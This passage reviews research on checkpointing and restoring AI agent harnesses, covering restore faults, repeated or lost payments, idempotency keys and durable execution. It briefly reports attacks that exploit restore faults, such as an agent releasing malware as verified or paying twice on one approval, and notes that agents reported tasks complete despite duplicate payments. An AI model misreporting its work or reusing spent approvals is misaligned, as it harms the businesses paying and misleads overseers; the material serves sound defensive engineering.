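A restore can also separate parts that the harness saved together. If a Cline user restores only the files, the log may contain an entry for a ledger line that no longer exists. Restoring only the conversation may leave a line in the ledger that has no entry in the log. Both options are useful in coding, where the user can explain what happened and the agent can reread the files, but they are riskier for an agent that works unattended.

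A checkpoint cannot capture the state of an external service, such as one that processes payments. If the agent pays an invoice after the checkpoint and is then restored from it, the payment service has a record of a request that is missing from the agent's restored log.

### Crab: saving only after turns that change something

Saving the whole sandbox after every turn would keep its files and programs consistent but would be slow. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that saving memory was the slow part. On their test machine, a snapshot of the files took at most 22 milliseconds, while 64 simultaneous copies of 1 GB of memory took 47 seconds. The median turn took 3.34 seconds, and 100 agents sharing the machine would typically request about 17 checkpoints a second.

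Most turns don't need a checkpoint, because the agent only reads a file or prints some text. The harness can't reliably identify these turns from the command. A command that runs a script might change files, start a server or do neither. Crab watches what actually changes in the operating system:

1. A proxy between the agent and the model waits for the agent's next request to the model. That request shows that the previous turn's tools have finished.
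2. An inspector checks whether files, running programs or their memory have changed since the last checkpoint. It ignores programs that started and ended in between.
3. Crab saves whichever parts have changed, or nothing, while the model is producing its reply.
4. If the reply arrives before the save is complete, the proxy holds it back.
5. Crab combines the new copy with the latest valid copy of any unchanged part. It makes the combination available for restores only when it is complete.

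Wu and colleagues tested three pairings of agent and benchmark on 100 tasks each. They chose tasks the agent had already solved, recorded each run, and replayed it with one crash at a random point. The table shows how many tasks still ended correctly.

| Agent and benchmark | Chat history only | Chat and files | Crab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| iFlow CLI, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
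| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks that often depend on programs that are currently running. SWE-bench tasks involve repairing existing code and are graded on the final change, so restoring the files was enough for them.

Restarting each task from scratch and saving everything after every turn also gave 100%, but Crab was faster. Compared with a run without crashes or checkpoints, Crab took at most 1.9% longer despite the crash. Restarting took up to 1.67 times as long, and saving everything took up to 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on the machine. Crab skipped the checkpoint on 70% to 87% of turns, and Wu and colleagues report that it cut checkpoint traffic by up to 87%. In 2,063 hand-labelled turns, the inspector missed no changes that a restore would need.

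The low scores for chat history are partly due to the use of recorded runs, in which an agent can't notice and repair what is missing. In a smaller test with 50 tasks, restoring only the chat succeeded in 6% of replays but 28% of runs with a live model. Restoring the files too succeeded in 48% of replays but 34% of live runs, because some live agents noticed the missing programs and made things worse while trying to fix them.

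Crab also poses a risk for agents that act outside the sandbox. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and a crash interrupts a command, Crab restores the sandbox and sends the command again. This is safe when the restore undoes everything the first attempt did. If the command sent a payment, the restore can't undo it, and the service may receive the payment twice.

### DeltaBox: saving only the changes

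*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work needed for each checkpoint. In its coding tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of the agent's process memory and about 0.005% of its files, so a full copy mostly duplicated unchanged data.

DeltaBox keeps files in layers. At a checkpoint, it makes the current layer read-only and adds an empty one for later changes. To roll back, it switches to the earlier set of layers. For memory, it uses fork, an operating-system call that duplicates a running process. The duplicate shares its memory with the original, and the system copies a page only when one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and creates a new working process from it when the agent rolls back. It captures files and memory while the agent is idle and makes the checkpoint available only when both are ready.

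Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with other systems, using agents that search for a code repair by trying one path, rolling back and trying another. Each search involved about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. The table gives mean times from their own server.

| System | Checkpoint | Restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| Copied files plus a standard Linux memory dump | 568 ms | 610 ms |
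| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

Restoring by rerunning the earlier commands, instead of loading saved memory, took 14.2 seconds each time. DeltaBox's checkpoints caused no delay because they finished while the agent was waiting for the model.

These times are for deliberate rollbacks on a machine that is still running. The frozen process is held in memory, so a crash of the virtual machine destroys it. To allow recovery from such a crash, DeltaBox also writes memory to a file in the background, but the 10.83 milliseconds don't include that write. A power cut could still erase the file while it is only in the page cache. Crab's tests are therefore better evidence about recovery from crashes, though DeltaBox's are better for judging the overhead of frequent rollbacks.

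The two approaches can be combined, since Crab controls when to save and DeltaBox makes each save faster. DeltaBox also has an optional mode that skips the checkpoint for steps that contain only commands known to be read-only. These steps accounted for 77% of checkpoints, close to the share of turns that Crab skipped.

DeltaBox saves and restores the agent's process and the files in the task's repository. Dong and colleagues state that it does not undo changes on remote services, and that undoing operations such as database writes requires the service's cooperation.

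### How often to save

When a checkpoint does delay the agent, saving too often wastes time and saving too rarely loses more work in a crash. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), gave a rule for the best interval:

T = √(2CM)

The best interval between checkpoints is √(2CM), where C is the time one checkpoint takes and M is the mean time between failures. If a checkpoint takes 2 seconds and failures come 4 hours (14,400 seconds) apart on average, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 14,400) = 240 seconds.

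The rule follows from adding up two costs. Saving every T seconds uses a fraction C/T of the running time. A failure comes at a random point between checkpoints, so it loses T/2 seconds of work on average, or a fraction T/(2M) of the running time. The total is

L(T) = C/T + T/(2M)

The sum C/T + T/(2M) is smallest when its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), is zero, which gives T² = 2CM. The two terms are then equal. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives the same rule by minimising lost time.

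| Interval | Time spent saving | Work lost to failures | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 3.33% | 0.21% | 3.54% |
| 4 minutes | 0.83% | 0.83% | 1.67% |
| 20 minutes | 0.17% | 4.17% | 4.33% |

Restart time after a crash doesn't affect the choice of checkpoint interval, because it is the same for every interval. The rule assumes that failures arrive at a steady average rate, that every save succeeds, and that the interval is much longer than the time a checkpoint takes and much shorter than the time between failures.

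With failures 4 hours apart, the best interval between checkpoints would be about 3 minutes for E2B and 18 seconds for DeltaBox, based on the checkpoint times that Dong and colleagues measured. If the whole save happens while the agent is waiting for the model, saving adds effectively no delay, and storage and disk traffic limit how often the agent can save. Some tools use a fixed interval. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives an example configuration for its Inspect testing software that saves every 15 minutes. For a 2-second checkpoint, that would be the best interval if failures came about 56 hours apart.

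Young's rule treats lost work only as lost time because it assumes the program can do the work again. That assumption doesn't hold for payments. With 240 seconds between checkpoints, a crash loses two minutes of work on average. If the invoice agent pays one invoice a minute, the restored log will be missing about two payments, and repeating them costs the company money. A shorter interval puts fewer payments at risk, but a crash can always happen between a payment and the save that records it.

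When an agent spends money, the harness should save the exact payment request before sending it and the receipt as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the next scheduled checkpoint. If the agent crashes between the two saves, the restored log at least shows which payment to check.

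## How an accurate restore can still leave an agent inconsistent

A harness can restore every byte of a checkpoint correctly and still leave the agent with a combination of states that never existed at the same time. Suppose the invoice agent's harness saves the conversation log at 10:00. By 10:10 the agent has corrected the ledger and paid two invoices, and then it crashes. After the restore, the log is from 10:00, the ledger is from 10:10, and the payment service has recorded two payments that don't appear in the log.

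### One agent, several points in time

*Safe to Resume?* gives a condition for a sound restore. For a checkpoint made at time t₀ and restored at time t₁, the paper's formula for the restored state, with saved parts s, unsaved parts ρ and outside world W, becomes

X = (s(t₀), ρ, W(t₁))

A restore is sound only if the resulting state is one the agent could have reached by following its workflow and rules without any rollback, and the agent's next actions are ones that such a run would allow. The paper calls this requirement execution continuity.

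The first half of the condition fails when the log records a correction that the ledger doesn't contain. The second half covers cases where the agent's own records look normal. For example, the restored records may show invoice 17 as approved but unpaid, which is true at some point in every run. If the payment has already gone out, the restored agent will next pay the invoice again on the same approval.

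The paper describes five faults that break the condition.

### Missing internal state

An accurate restore can still leave an agent inconsistent if the checkpoint omits part of the agent's own state that is needed for the rest of the task, and that part comes back in a different version.

State left out of a checkpoint can be older than the state restored from it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent checks a deployment manifest, a file that specifies what software to install, and the framework saves "validated = true" in the checkpoint. The manifest is in a temporary workspace outside the checkpoint. After a crash, the harness rebuilds the workspace from a template, and the agent deploys a manifest that nobody has checked.

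Memory can also be newer than the restored session. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, rewound sessions in Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents. The session correctly hid the rewound turns, but the component that copies conversations into long-term memory read the unfiltered log and copied rewound turns in six of nine histories. If a user rewound the invoice agent to remove a wrong account number, the number could return in a later session. Filtering the copied turns fixed all nine histories, but anything an external memory store had received before the rewind stayed there.

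The state that a restore misses can be on the model's server. The model retains nothing between calls, but some servers keep a cache of text they have already processed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, found that a cache retained after a rollback changed a later decision in 25 of 63 test cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text.

### Saved parts that disagree

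A checkpoint system can cover all the relevant parts of an agent's state but restore them from incompatible moments, so they don't form a consistent cut. For example, an agent patches a vulnerable file, runs the tests and records "tests passed". The restore then brings back the conversation from after the tests and the files from before the patch. The agent submits the vulnerable file without repeating the patch or the tests.

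A similar conflict can arise when a harness rolls back only one part of a task. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that reads three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, and then sends invitations for one of those times. The calendar data turns out to be stale. The framework lets the assistant redo the first step alone, but the invitations now refer to a time that may not be on the new list.

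Yang and colleagues compared recovery methods in four settings, using a system based on LangGraph. That system's checkpoint restore succeeded in three settings and failed in the fourth, where a scheduling agent had already submitted work that depended on the failed step. Their own system does not roll back output that finished work has used, and it succeeded in all four. In the fourth setting it repeated one action, while rerunning the whole task repeated about 25. They describe a full rerun as always safe, but this is doubtful for a task that sends invitations, because the rerun might send them again.

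### Changed outside conditions

Saved state often includes assumptions about the world. Let Γ(s, W) equal 1 if the assumptions in s are true in world W, and 0 if they aren't. The fault occurs when

Γ(s(t₀), W(t₀)) = 1 and Γ(s(t₀), W(t₁)) = 0

A checkpoint may contain a list of employees who can receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company between the checkpoint and the restore, the restored list still includes that person, and the agent may send them the next document.

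An agent's assumptions can also become outdated while it waits, even without a restore. Zhang and colleagues had one session request approval to change a file, and a second session change the same file before the first could proceed. The first session's approval still passed every check the software made, and its write erased the newer version. The researchers then added a check comparing the file's current version with the one the approval referred to. In a controlled test, this blocked all 160 conflicting writes and allowed all 140 valid ones. The software must compare the versions and write the file in one atomic step, or the file could change between the two.

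### A rerun that chooses differently

After a restore, the agent repeats the work that followed the checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* represents an event as (a, ξ), where a is the operation and ξ is the set of unpredictable factors that affect its result. The rerun has the same a but a different ξ. This becomes a fault when the new result matters to the task and the system doesn't reconcile it with the decisions made for the original run. For example, a manager's approval to buy from one supplier might still be on file when the rerun chooses another.

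Reruns can also give an agent repeated chances to get the wrong answer. Suppose a release agent tests a random sample of a program's features, finds a defect, and crashes before saving that result. The next run draws a different sample, misses the defect and releases the program. If each sample has an 80% chance of revealing the defect, a single run misses it 20% of the time. If the agent crashes before saving each detection and gets up to three tries, the chance that it releases the defective program is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

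Developers can't remove this variation just by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding in the graphics processors that run the model can still change the output. In the paper's test with simulated services, all ten runs with a restore repeated an action that had already gone through, compared with none of the ten runs without a restore.

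### Forgotten external effects

Suppose an agent takes an action after a checkpoint, changing its own state from s to s′ and the outside world from W to W′. Restoring the checkpoint returns the agent to s but leaves the world in W′, so the agent has no record of the action even though its effect remains.

If an agent acts and then crashes before recording the action, it may repeat the action or lose track of its result even after an accurate restore. For example, an agent replacing a cloud credential requests a new one, intending to record its identifier and then revoke the old one, but crashes before recording anything. After the restore, it requests another credential, and the first replacement stays active but untracked.

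In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains a one-time approval and authorises payment to a supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. If the harness relied only on the restored workspace, it could request the approval again or let the agent continue with the other supplier. They argue that the harness must base its decision on a record that the agent cannot change.

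They also prove that a list of every call and approval isn't enough for this, because two records with identical lists can require opposite decisions if the links between the calls and approvals differ. If a restored agent sends "approve purchase 42", the text alone doesn't show whether the agent is referring to the existing approval or requesting a new one.

### How often the faults appeared

*Safe to Resume?* tested five systems for all five faults. It used 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which includes databases and a simulated household. Each system ran all 347 tasks, for a total of 1,735 runs.

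After each task, the researchers used the system's own restore function to restore one randomly chosen checkpoint from the run. Software built on a language model had already reconstructed which steps depended on which pieces of state. A validator then checked whether the suspected faults appeared after the restore, and repeated the later steps three times to see whether the choices differed. The table shows how many of each system's 347 runs had each fault, and a run can have more than one.

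| Fault | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All 1,735 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Saved parts that disagree | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 (28.2%) |
| Changed outside conditions | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 (11.4%) |
| A rerun that chooses differently | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 (67.7%) |
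| Forgotten external effects | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 (2.3%) |

The recovery boundary explains much of the pattern. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's state at a single point in the workflow, so the parts of that state agree with each other, but they leave out the workspace. Hermes and Cline save files but don't always return the conversation to the same moment. Hermes removes only the latest conversation turn, even if the user restores a much older set of files. E2B saves a sandbox's files and memory together, which prevented both internal faults in this test. A restore could still miss state if the harness ran outside the sandbox.

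The paper attributes Cline's disagreements to the option of restoring files and conversation separately, so the 249 cases may not reflect what happens when a user restores both. Zhang and colleagues tested Cline's restore function in five ways, including repeated restores and compaction, and found no faults.

CrewAI's zero for changed outside conditions is harder to interpret. The paper's explanation is that CrewAI saves at the start of a task, before the agent depends on anything outside. But in the paper's description of the experiment, CrewAI saves after each completed task.

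Forgotten external effects were rare because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services. The agents mostly worked with local files, databases and simulated rooms. The 2.3% figure therefore doesn't apply to an agent that mainly makes payments. Failures were far more common in a separate test in the same paper, where every workflow included an external action.

### Hazards and actual harm

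The study defines security-relevant state broadly, as anything that could make the task fail or alter its outcome if it changed, such as a half-finished source file. The 67.2% figure for missing state therefore means that the restore often changed something the task depended on, but it doesn't measure how often an agent then did damage. An agent might notice the missing file and recreate it, and a rerun can take a different path and still reach a correct answer. The paper describes its findings as hazards whose consequences depend on the application.

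Restoring from random checkpoints probably raised the rates too. After a crash, a harness usually loads the latest checkpoint. A random checkpoint is often older, so the agent's files and the outside world have had more time to change. The results are therefore more representative of a user deliberately rewinding an agent than of ordinary crash recovery.

All the agents used one model, DeepSeek-v4, which also helped reconstruct the traces. Another model might vary less between reruns or use outside services differently. The researchers checked every case by hand and found that 98.7% of the faults their software reported were real by the study's definition. The software found 99.9% of all such faults, but only 90% of the forgotten external effects. These checks make the counts reliable under the study's definition of a fault, which is broad.

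Task failures after a crash are a more direct measure of harm. In the live-model test that Wu and colleagues ran for Crab, agents solved at most about a third of previously solved tasks after the chat was restored, with or without the files. Agents that started over solved all of them, but the median task took 1.55 times as long. Each task had one crash and no attacker, but the test used only one benchmark.

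*Safe to Resume?* also demonstrated that an attacker can exploit these faults:

| System | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Hermes | The agent released a repository containing malware as verified |
| Cline | A mail-forwarding rule intended for a test mailbox went into effect on a real one |
| LangGraph | The agent paid twice on one approval |

In each case, an attacker could influence the agent's instructions or a service it used, but did not alter a checkpoint or the restore software. The researchers also built attacks from 30 other findings, and all of them worked. This is good evidence that the hazards are exploitable, but it doesn't show how often accidents would cause the same damage. The double payment is the easiest to imagine happening by accident, because it requires only a failure between the payment and the next checkpoint.

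### Tying a test result to the files it covers

The note "tests passed" doesn't identify the files the agent tested, so it appears to refer to whatever is in the workspace. Suppose the agent patches version A of a program to make version B, tests B and saves the note. If a restore replaces B with A but keeps the note, a real test result now appears to apply to files the agent never tested. The same could happen to the invoice agent if it saved "ledger matches bank statement" and a restore then brought back an older ledger.

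A harness can prevent this by storing a cryptographic hash of the files, a stronger kind of checksum, with the result. in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a standard format for claims about software, identifies the files a claim covers by their hashes and ignores their names when matching them. *Loop Engineering* (2026) applies a similar rule to coding agents. A task can close only if every required claim has a passing result for the current version:

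e.version = H(G) and e.result = pass

An agent has tested version B of its work and stored the result with that version's hash. If a restore brings back version A, its hash doesn't match the stored one, so the agent has to run the tests again. If a later restore brings back version B, the old result is valid again. A check based only on dates could miss both changes.

The harness still has to decide which files to include in the hash, because a module's test can fail when another module it uses changes. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) compared three choices on five public code repositories, changing four modules at random each time.

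| What the hash covers | Results to recheck | Necessary rechecks missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested module only | 2–57% | 23–68% |
| The module and everything it depends on | 8–82% | None |
| The whole repository | 100% | None |

The middle option rechecks exactly the results the change could have affected, provided the software tracks every dependency. Tiwari and colleagues warn that their tool can miss some, such as modules that a program loads only while running. A hash of the code also doesn't reflect changes to a database or another running service, so the versions of any that a result depends on need to be recorded too.

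### Replacing "now" with a date

Vague wording creates a similar problem. *Safe to Resume?* found 1,357 phrases in its runs (about 0.8 per run) that made saved state depend on outside context. The most common were "now" (222 times), "current state" (178), "this environment" (87) and "currently" (83). Others included "earlier" and "previous run".

Phrases such as "current balance" and "this week" can change meaning after a restore. If the invoice agent saves "the current balance covers this week's invoices" on Monday and reads it after a restore the following Monday, both the balance and the week have changed. The paper recommends storing concrete times, versions and identifiers. A better note would be "account Main held $9,200 at 10:00 on 30 November 2026, enough for invoices 14 to 19". The balance may still be out of date, but the harness can calculate its age from the timestamp and check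 the account again.

More specific records should also reduce the variation between reruns. The paper found that reruns diverged more when the saved state left out the order of steps, the conditions for success or details of the environment. "Test and release" specifies none of these. "Run the full test suite on version B in the staging environment, and release only if every test passes" leaves the restored agent fewer ways to diverge.

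## External actions repeated or lost around a crash

To settle invoice 17, the invoice agent has to send $740 through the payment service and record the payment in its own storage. No transaction covers both steps, so one has to come first, and a crash can happen between them.

### Paying first or recording first

| Order | After a crash between the steps | What the restored agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
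| Pay, then record | The supplier has the money, but the invoice looks unpaid | Pays again |
| Record, then pay | The supplier has no money, but the invoice looks paid | Never pays |

Adding a third step, such as recording an "about to pay" note, doesn't solve the problem by itself. The agent's storage contains the same note whether the crash came just before the request left or just after, so no rule based only on that storage can be correct in both cases.

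*Safe to Resume?* tested both orders in 96 workflows. The researchers built two versions of each workflow, injected a failure between the two steps, and resumed from the latest checkpoint with the framework's own recovery function. They counted the recovery as failed if the agent repeated an action or skipped one it had never performed.

| External action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
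| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

Every run had a failure in the gap, so the test confirms that neither order is safe but doesn't measure how often crashes happen there. If the gap lasts g seconds and crashes come M seconds apart on average, the chance that a crash falls in a particular payment's gap is about g/M. With a 2-second gap and a crash every four hours, that is 2/14,400, or about one payment in 7,200.

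The gap between an external action and its saved record is longer when a framework saves only at the end of a step. In the LangGraph workflow that paid twice on one approval, a single step sent the payment and then checked the receipt, so a failure during the check could lose the record of the payment. Even without a crash, a timeout can leave the agent without confirmation of whether the payment went through.

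### The output commit problem

Researchers studied this difficulty as the "output commit problem" long before language models. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover dispensed money. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends that output. The system in Strom and Yemini's 1980s patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, does this by holding back a message to a printer until it has logged every earlier message on which that message depends.

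Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, use a coin flip to show how a crash can make a program's output inconsistent. A program flips a coin, prints "heads" and crashes. After the restart it flips again and prints "tails". Either output would be correct alone, but no correct run prints both. The program can prevent this by saving the result before printing it. An agent's model can likewise produce a different output after a restart, so the harness has to save the model's chosen action before carrying it out.

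Saving the result of a coin flip doesn't stop a program from printing "heads" again after a crash. Lowell and colleagues accept such repeats as correct recovery, because preventing them is very hard and users can probably overlook them. A company can't overlook a repeated payment, so it needs the payment service to help remove duplicates.

### Saving the request before sending it

The service can help by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it perform repeated copies of a request only once. The harness then handles a payment in three steps:

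1. It generates a key and saves it with the exact request, the approval behind it and the status "pending". It flushes this record to disk.
2. It sends the request with the key.
3. It saves the service's reply, marks the invoice as paid and marks the approval as spent, all in one transaction.

After a crash, the harness finds any pending record and resends the same request with the same key, without calling the model. It doesn't need to check whether the first request went through. If that request never left, the key is new to the service, which makes the payment. If it did go through, the service matches the key to the earlier request and returns the original reply.

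Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that resending a payment request with the same key until the service replies results in exactly one payment, whether the first request never ran, succeeded, is still in progress, completed half a batch or arrived twice. Resending ensures that the payment happens, and the key prevents duplicates. The proof assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and continues an interrupted batch from where it stopped.

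Li also tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services that lost replies, delayed requests and caused other faults. When every operation that changed something accepted an optional key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and all the remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. When software outside the model attached the keys, 99% of runs completed every action exactly once. The harness should therefore generate the key, even if the model usually supplies one.

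### What the service must provide

A payment service has the same ordering problem internally, but it can save the key and the payment in one transaction because it controls both records.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposed a common format for keys on the web. Under the draft, a service publishes how long it keeps keys. It returns an error if a key is reused with different request contents, or if the first request with that key is still running. The draft expired in April 2026, and companies use different names and formats for their keys. Harness developers have to check each service's documentation, because a service may ignore a key it doesn't support.

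Services also differ in how long they keep keys and what they do after an error. The table draws on Stripe's *API v2 overview*, which covers both versions of the payment company's API, and Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests*.

| Service | How long a key works | Response to a repeat of a failed request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe, version 1 | 24 hours | Returns the saved error |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days | Tries again without repeating side effects |
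| Lead Bank | 48 hours | May try again, depending on the error |

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company treats a request that reuses a key as new once it has deleted the original key. If the invoice agent crashes on Friday evening and resends a request on Monday morning, a key that expires after 24 or 48 hours may no longer prevent a second payment. The harness should save the time of the first attempt and, once the key may have expired, look up the payment instead of resending the request.

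If version 1 of Stripe's API has saved an error under an idempotency key, repeating the request with that key returns the same error until the key expires. The harness needs a new key to try again, but it must first confirm that the original attempt moved no money.

### When the outcome is unknown and the service accepts no keys

Without keys, the harness can check whether the payment exists before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that does this. If the check returns "true", the action succeeded and the software stops. "False" allows a retry, and "unknown" makes the software wait and check again, because some services take time to show a completed action. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues note that, without keys, there is still a small window in which a retry can cause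 a duplicate.

Li's results suggest that the window can be large. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the strongest models, told to perform every action exactly once, caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they checked, found the completed action and stopped. When the original request was still in progress, they caused duplicates in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, and checking before a retry couldn't help because the duplicate didn't come from a retry.

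Li proves that no amount of checking solves the case of a request still in progress unless the agent knows how long a request can take. A request that will never run and one that will run in an hour look the same until the hour is up. An agent that eventually retries in the first case will also retry in the second if the delay is long enough. If the service guarantees that requests finish within Δ seconds and that results appear within λ seconds after that, the agent can wait

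Δ + λ

seconds after sending the request and then check safely. Few services publish such a limit. In Li's test with delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour of waiting per run worked less well than keys.

If the outcome is still unknown, the harness has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the first payment went through, D the cost of a duplicate and L the cost of leaving the invoice unpaid. Resending is the cheaper choice only if

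pD < (1 − p)L, or equivalently p < L / (D + L)

If a second $740 payment would be unrecoverable and paying the invoice late would add a $20 fee, the agent should resend only if p, the probability that the first payment went through, is below 20/760, or about 2.6%. The agent will rarely be that sure the payment failed, so it should record the payment as "unknown" and ask a person. Resending a status message to the manager is reasonable because a duplicate would do little harm.

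The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this record. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

### A restored model writes a new request

The usual advice for recovery is to make every step safe to repeat. AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* tells agent developers to do this before they add checkpoints, and to send idempotency keys with external calls. It defines such a step as one that produces the same result when rerun with the same input.

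A restored agent may not supply the same input, because the model may word its request differently. If the model also generates the key, it will probably generate a different one. In an example from Zheng and colleagues' paper on ACRFence, an agent transfers $500 under a random reference number. After a restore, it repeats the transfer under a new number, so the bank treats the second request as a separate payment and the recipient gets $1,000 in total.

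Computing the idempotency key from the request doesn't reliably prevent repeated actions after a restore. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request contents and the time period. A harness that recomputed this key after a restore would get a different one if the model had changed a word of the request or the next time period had begun. Stripe's version 2 generates a random key for any request that arrives without one, so a request composed again after a restore would also get a different key.

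Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model and found that all ten restored runs repeated an action, while none of the ten controls did. The simulated services included a bank that could reject repeated reference numbers. The test was small, used only one model, and placed each checkpoint just before an irreversible action, which made repeats likely.

The contrast with Li's 4% is still informative because Li's agents usually had their first attempt, including its key, in context when they retried, whereas the restored agents had lost the attempt and the key.

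A harness can keep a table outside the recovery boundary that assigns one random key to each payment due, so that the key doesn't depend on the model's wording. "Invoice 17, first payment" then has the same key before and after any restore. If the restored model retries the payment with a different amount, a service such as Stripe returns an error instead of paying. A genuine second instalment needs its own entry in the table, and the model shouldn't be able to create that entry alone.

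Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 issue reports of related problems from 12 agent frameworks, including emails that CrewAI sent again and repeated charges in n8n, a workflow tool. They found no framework that guaranteed each tool call would run exactly once. The reports suggest that the problem is widespread, but they can't be used to rank the frameworks. The number of reports depends partly on how many people use a framework, and some concern other faults, such as an undo function in the code editor Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

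### Durable execution

If the problem is that the model composes a different request after a crash, the harness can save the model's output and reuse it. Durable execution engines do this for every step of a program. van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, describes the method on the blog of Restate, a company that makes such an engine. The engine saves the result of each model call and tool call in a journal before the program continues. For the invoice agent, the journal might contain:

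| Step | Saved result |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Read invoice 17 | "$740, Harlow Ltd" |
| 2. Ask the model what to do | "Pay $740 from account Main" |
| 3. Generate a key | K1 |
| 4. Send the payment with the key | None yet |

Suppose the machine loses power during step 4. The engine starts the program again from the beginning but returns the saved results for steps 1 to 3 instead of running those steps again. The model doesn't choose again, so step 4 sends the same request with K1.

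Restoring a checkpoint is less precise than saving each action as a separate step. Van Dongen gives the example of a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and then writes to a database. If the process crashes after the email, restoring a checkpoint from before the tool call repeats the service call and the email before writing to the database. An engine that saved each action separately runs only the database write.

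The method depends on what Elnozahy and colleagues call the piecewise deterministic assumption. The system must be able to identify every unpredictable event and log enough to replay it, and the program must behave identically between those events. An agent fits this assumption better than its varied behaviour suggests, because much of the variation comes from model calls and tool results, which the harness receives as text and can easily save. But the replay can still diverge if the harness reads the clock outside a logged step and uses the time to choose an action.

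Changes to the program can also break a replay. In van Dongen's example, a developer changes a fraud-checking tool's scale from 0–10 to 0–100 while an agent is waiting for approval. The agent's saved score of 10 was the highest risk on the old scale but looks low on the new one. Restate avoids this by finishing each run on the version of the code it started with.

### Where replay stops working

A crash inside a step can still repeat an external action. If the payment goes out in step 4 and the machine fails before the engine saves the reply, the engine will run step 4 again. Replay makes the second request identical to the first, but the service still has to recognise the key to avoid paying twice. If a developer puts several payments in one step, rerunning the step repeats all of them, so each payment needs its own step and key.

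Replay can also repeat the crash. If the model's output triggered a bug in the harness, replaying that output from the journal triggers the bug again. Lowell and colleagues identified this problem in ordinary programs, which must save enough work to hide a failure from the user but discard enough to avoid failing again. These requirements conflicted in more than 90% of the application faults they studied and in 3–15% of operating-system faults. To get past such a crash, someone may have to discard part of the journal and have the model generate its output again.

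Replay can't make it safe to rewind an agent deliberately by discarding part of its journal. A user who rewinds an agent usually wants a different result, so the engine can't reuse the outputs recorded after the chosen point. The model composes new requests, but the earlier payments remain in place. Durable execution therefore works well for crash recovery, but a rewind needs records that it doesn't change.

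### Approvals that become usable again

The list of spent approvals is one of those records, because a rewind can bring back an approval without the payment that used it.

Zheng and colleagues tested single-use approvals with two kinds of service. The stateless service checked only the approval's digital signature, which proves who issued it but not whether anyone has used it. It accepted a spent approval in both trials. The other service kept a list of spent approvals and rejected every attempt to reuse one. Two trials are weak evidence for a rate, but the stateless service's result follows from its design, since a valid signature stays valid however often the agent presents it.

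The list must also be outside the recovery boundary. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and other secrets. In the report, a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a database snapshot taken before Vault had removed the token.

For the invoice agent, the payment tool could tie each approval to one invoice, amount, recipient and idempotency key. The harness could then resend an interrupted payment with the same approval and key, but it couldn't use that approval for anything else.

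### ACRFence's proposed log of effects

ACRFence, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, would extend this protection to other irreversible actions. A program between the agent and its tools would log each irreversible call with the tool's name, its arguments, and its run and branch. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as times and reference numbers, and compare those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and recipient.

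- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the saved response without repeating the action.
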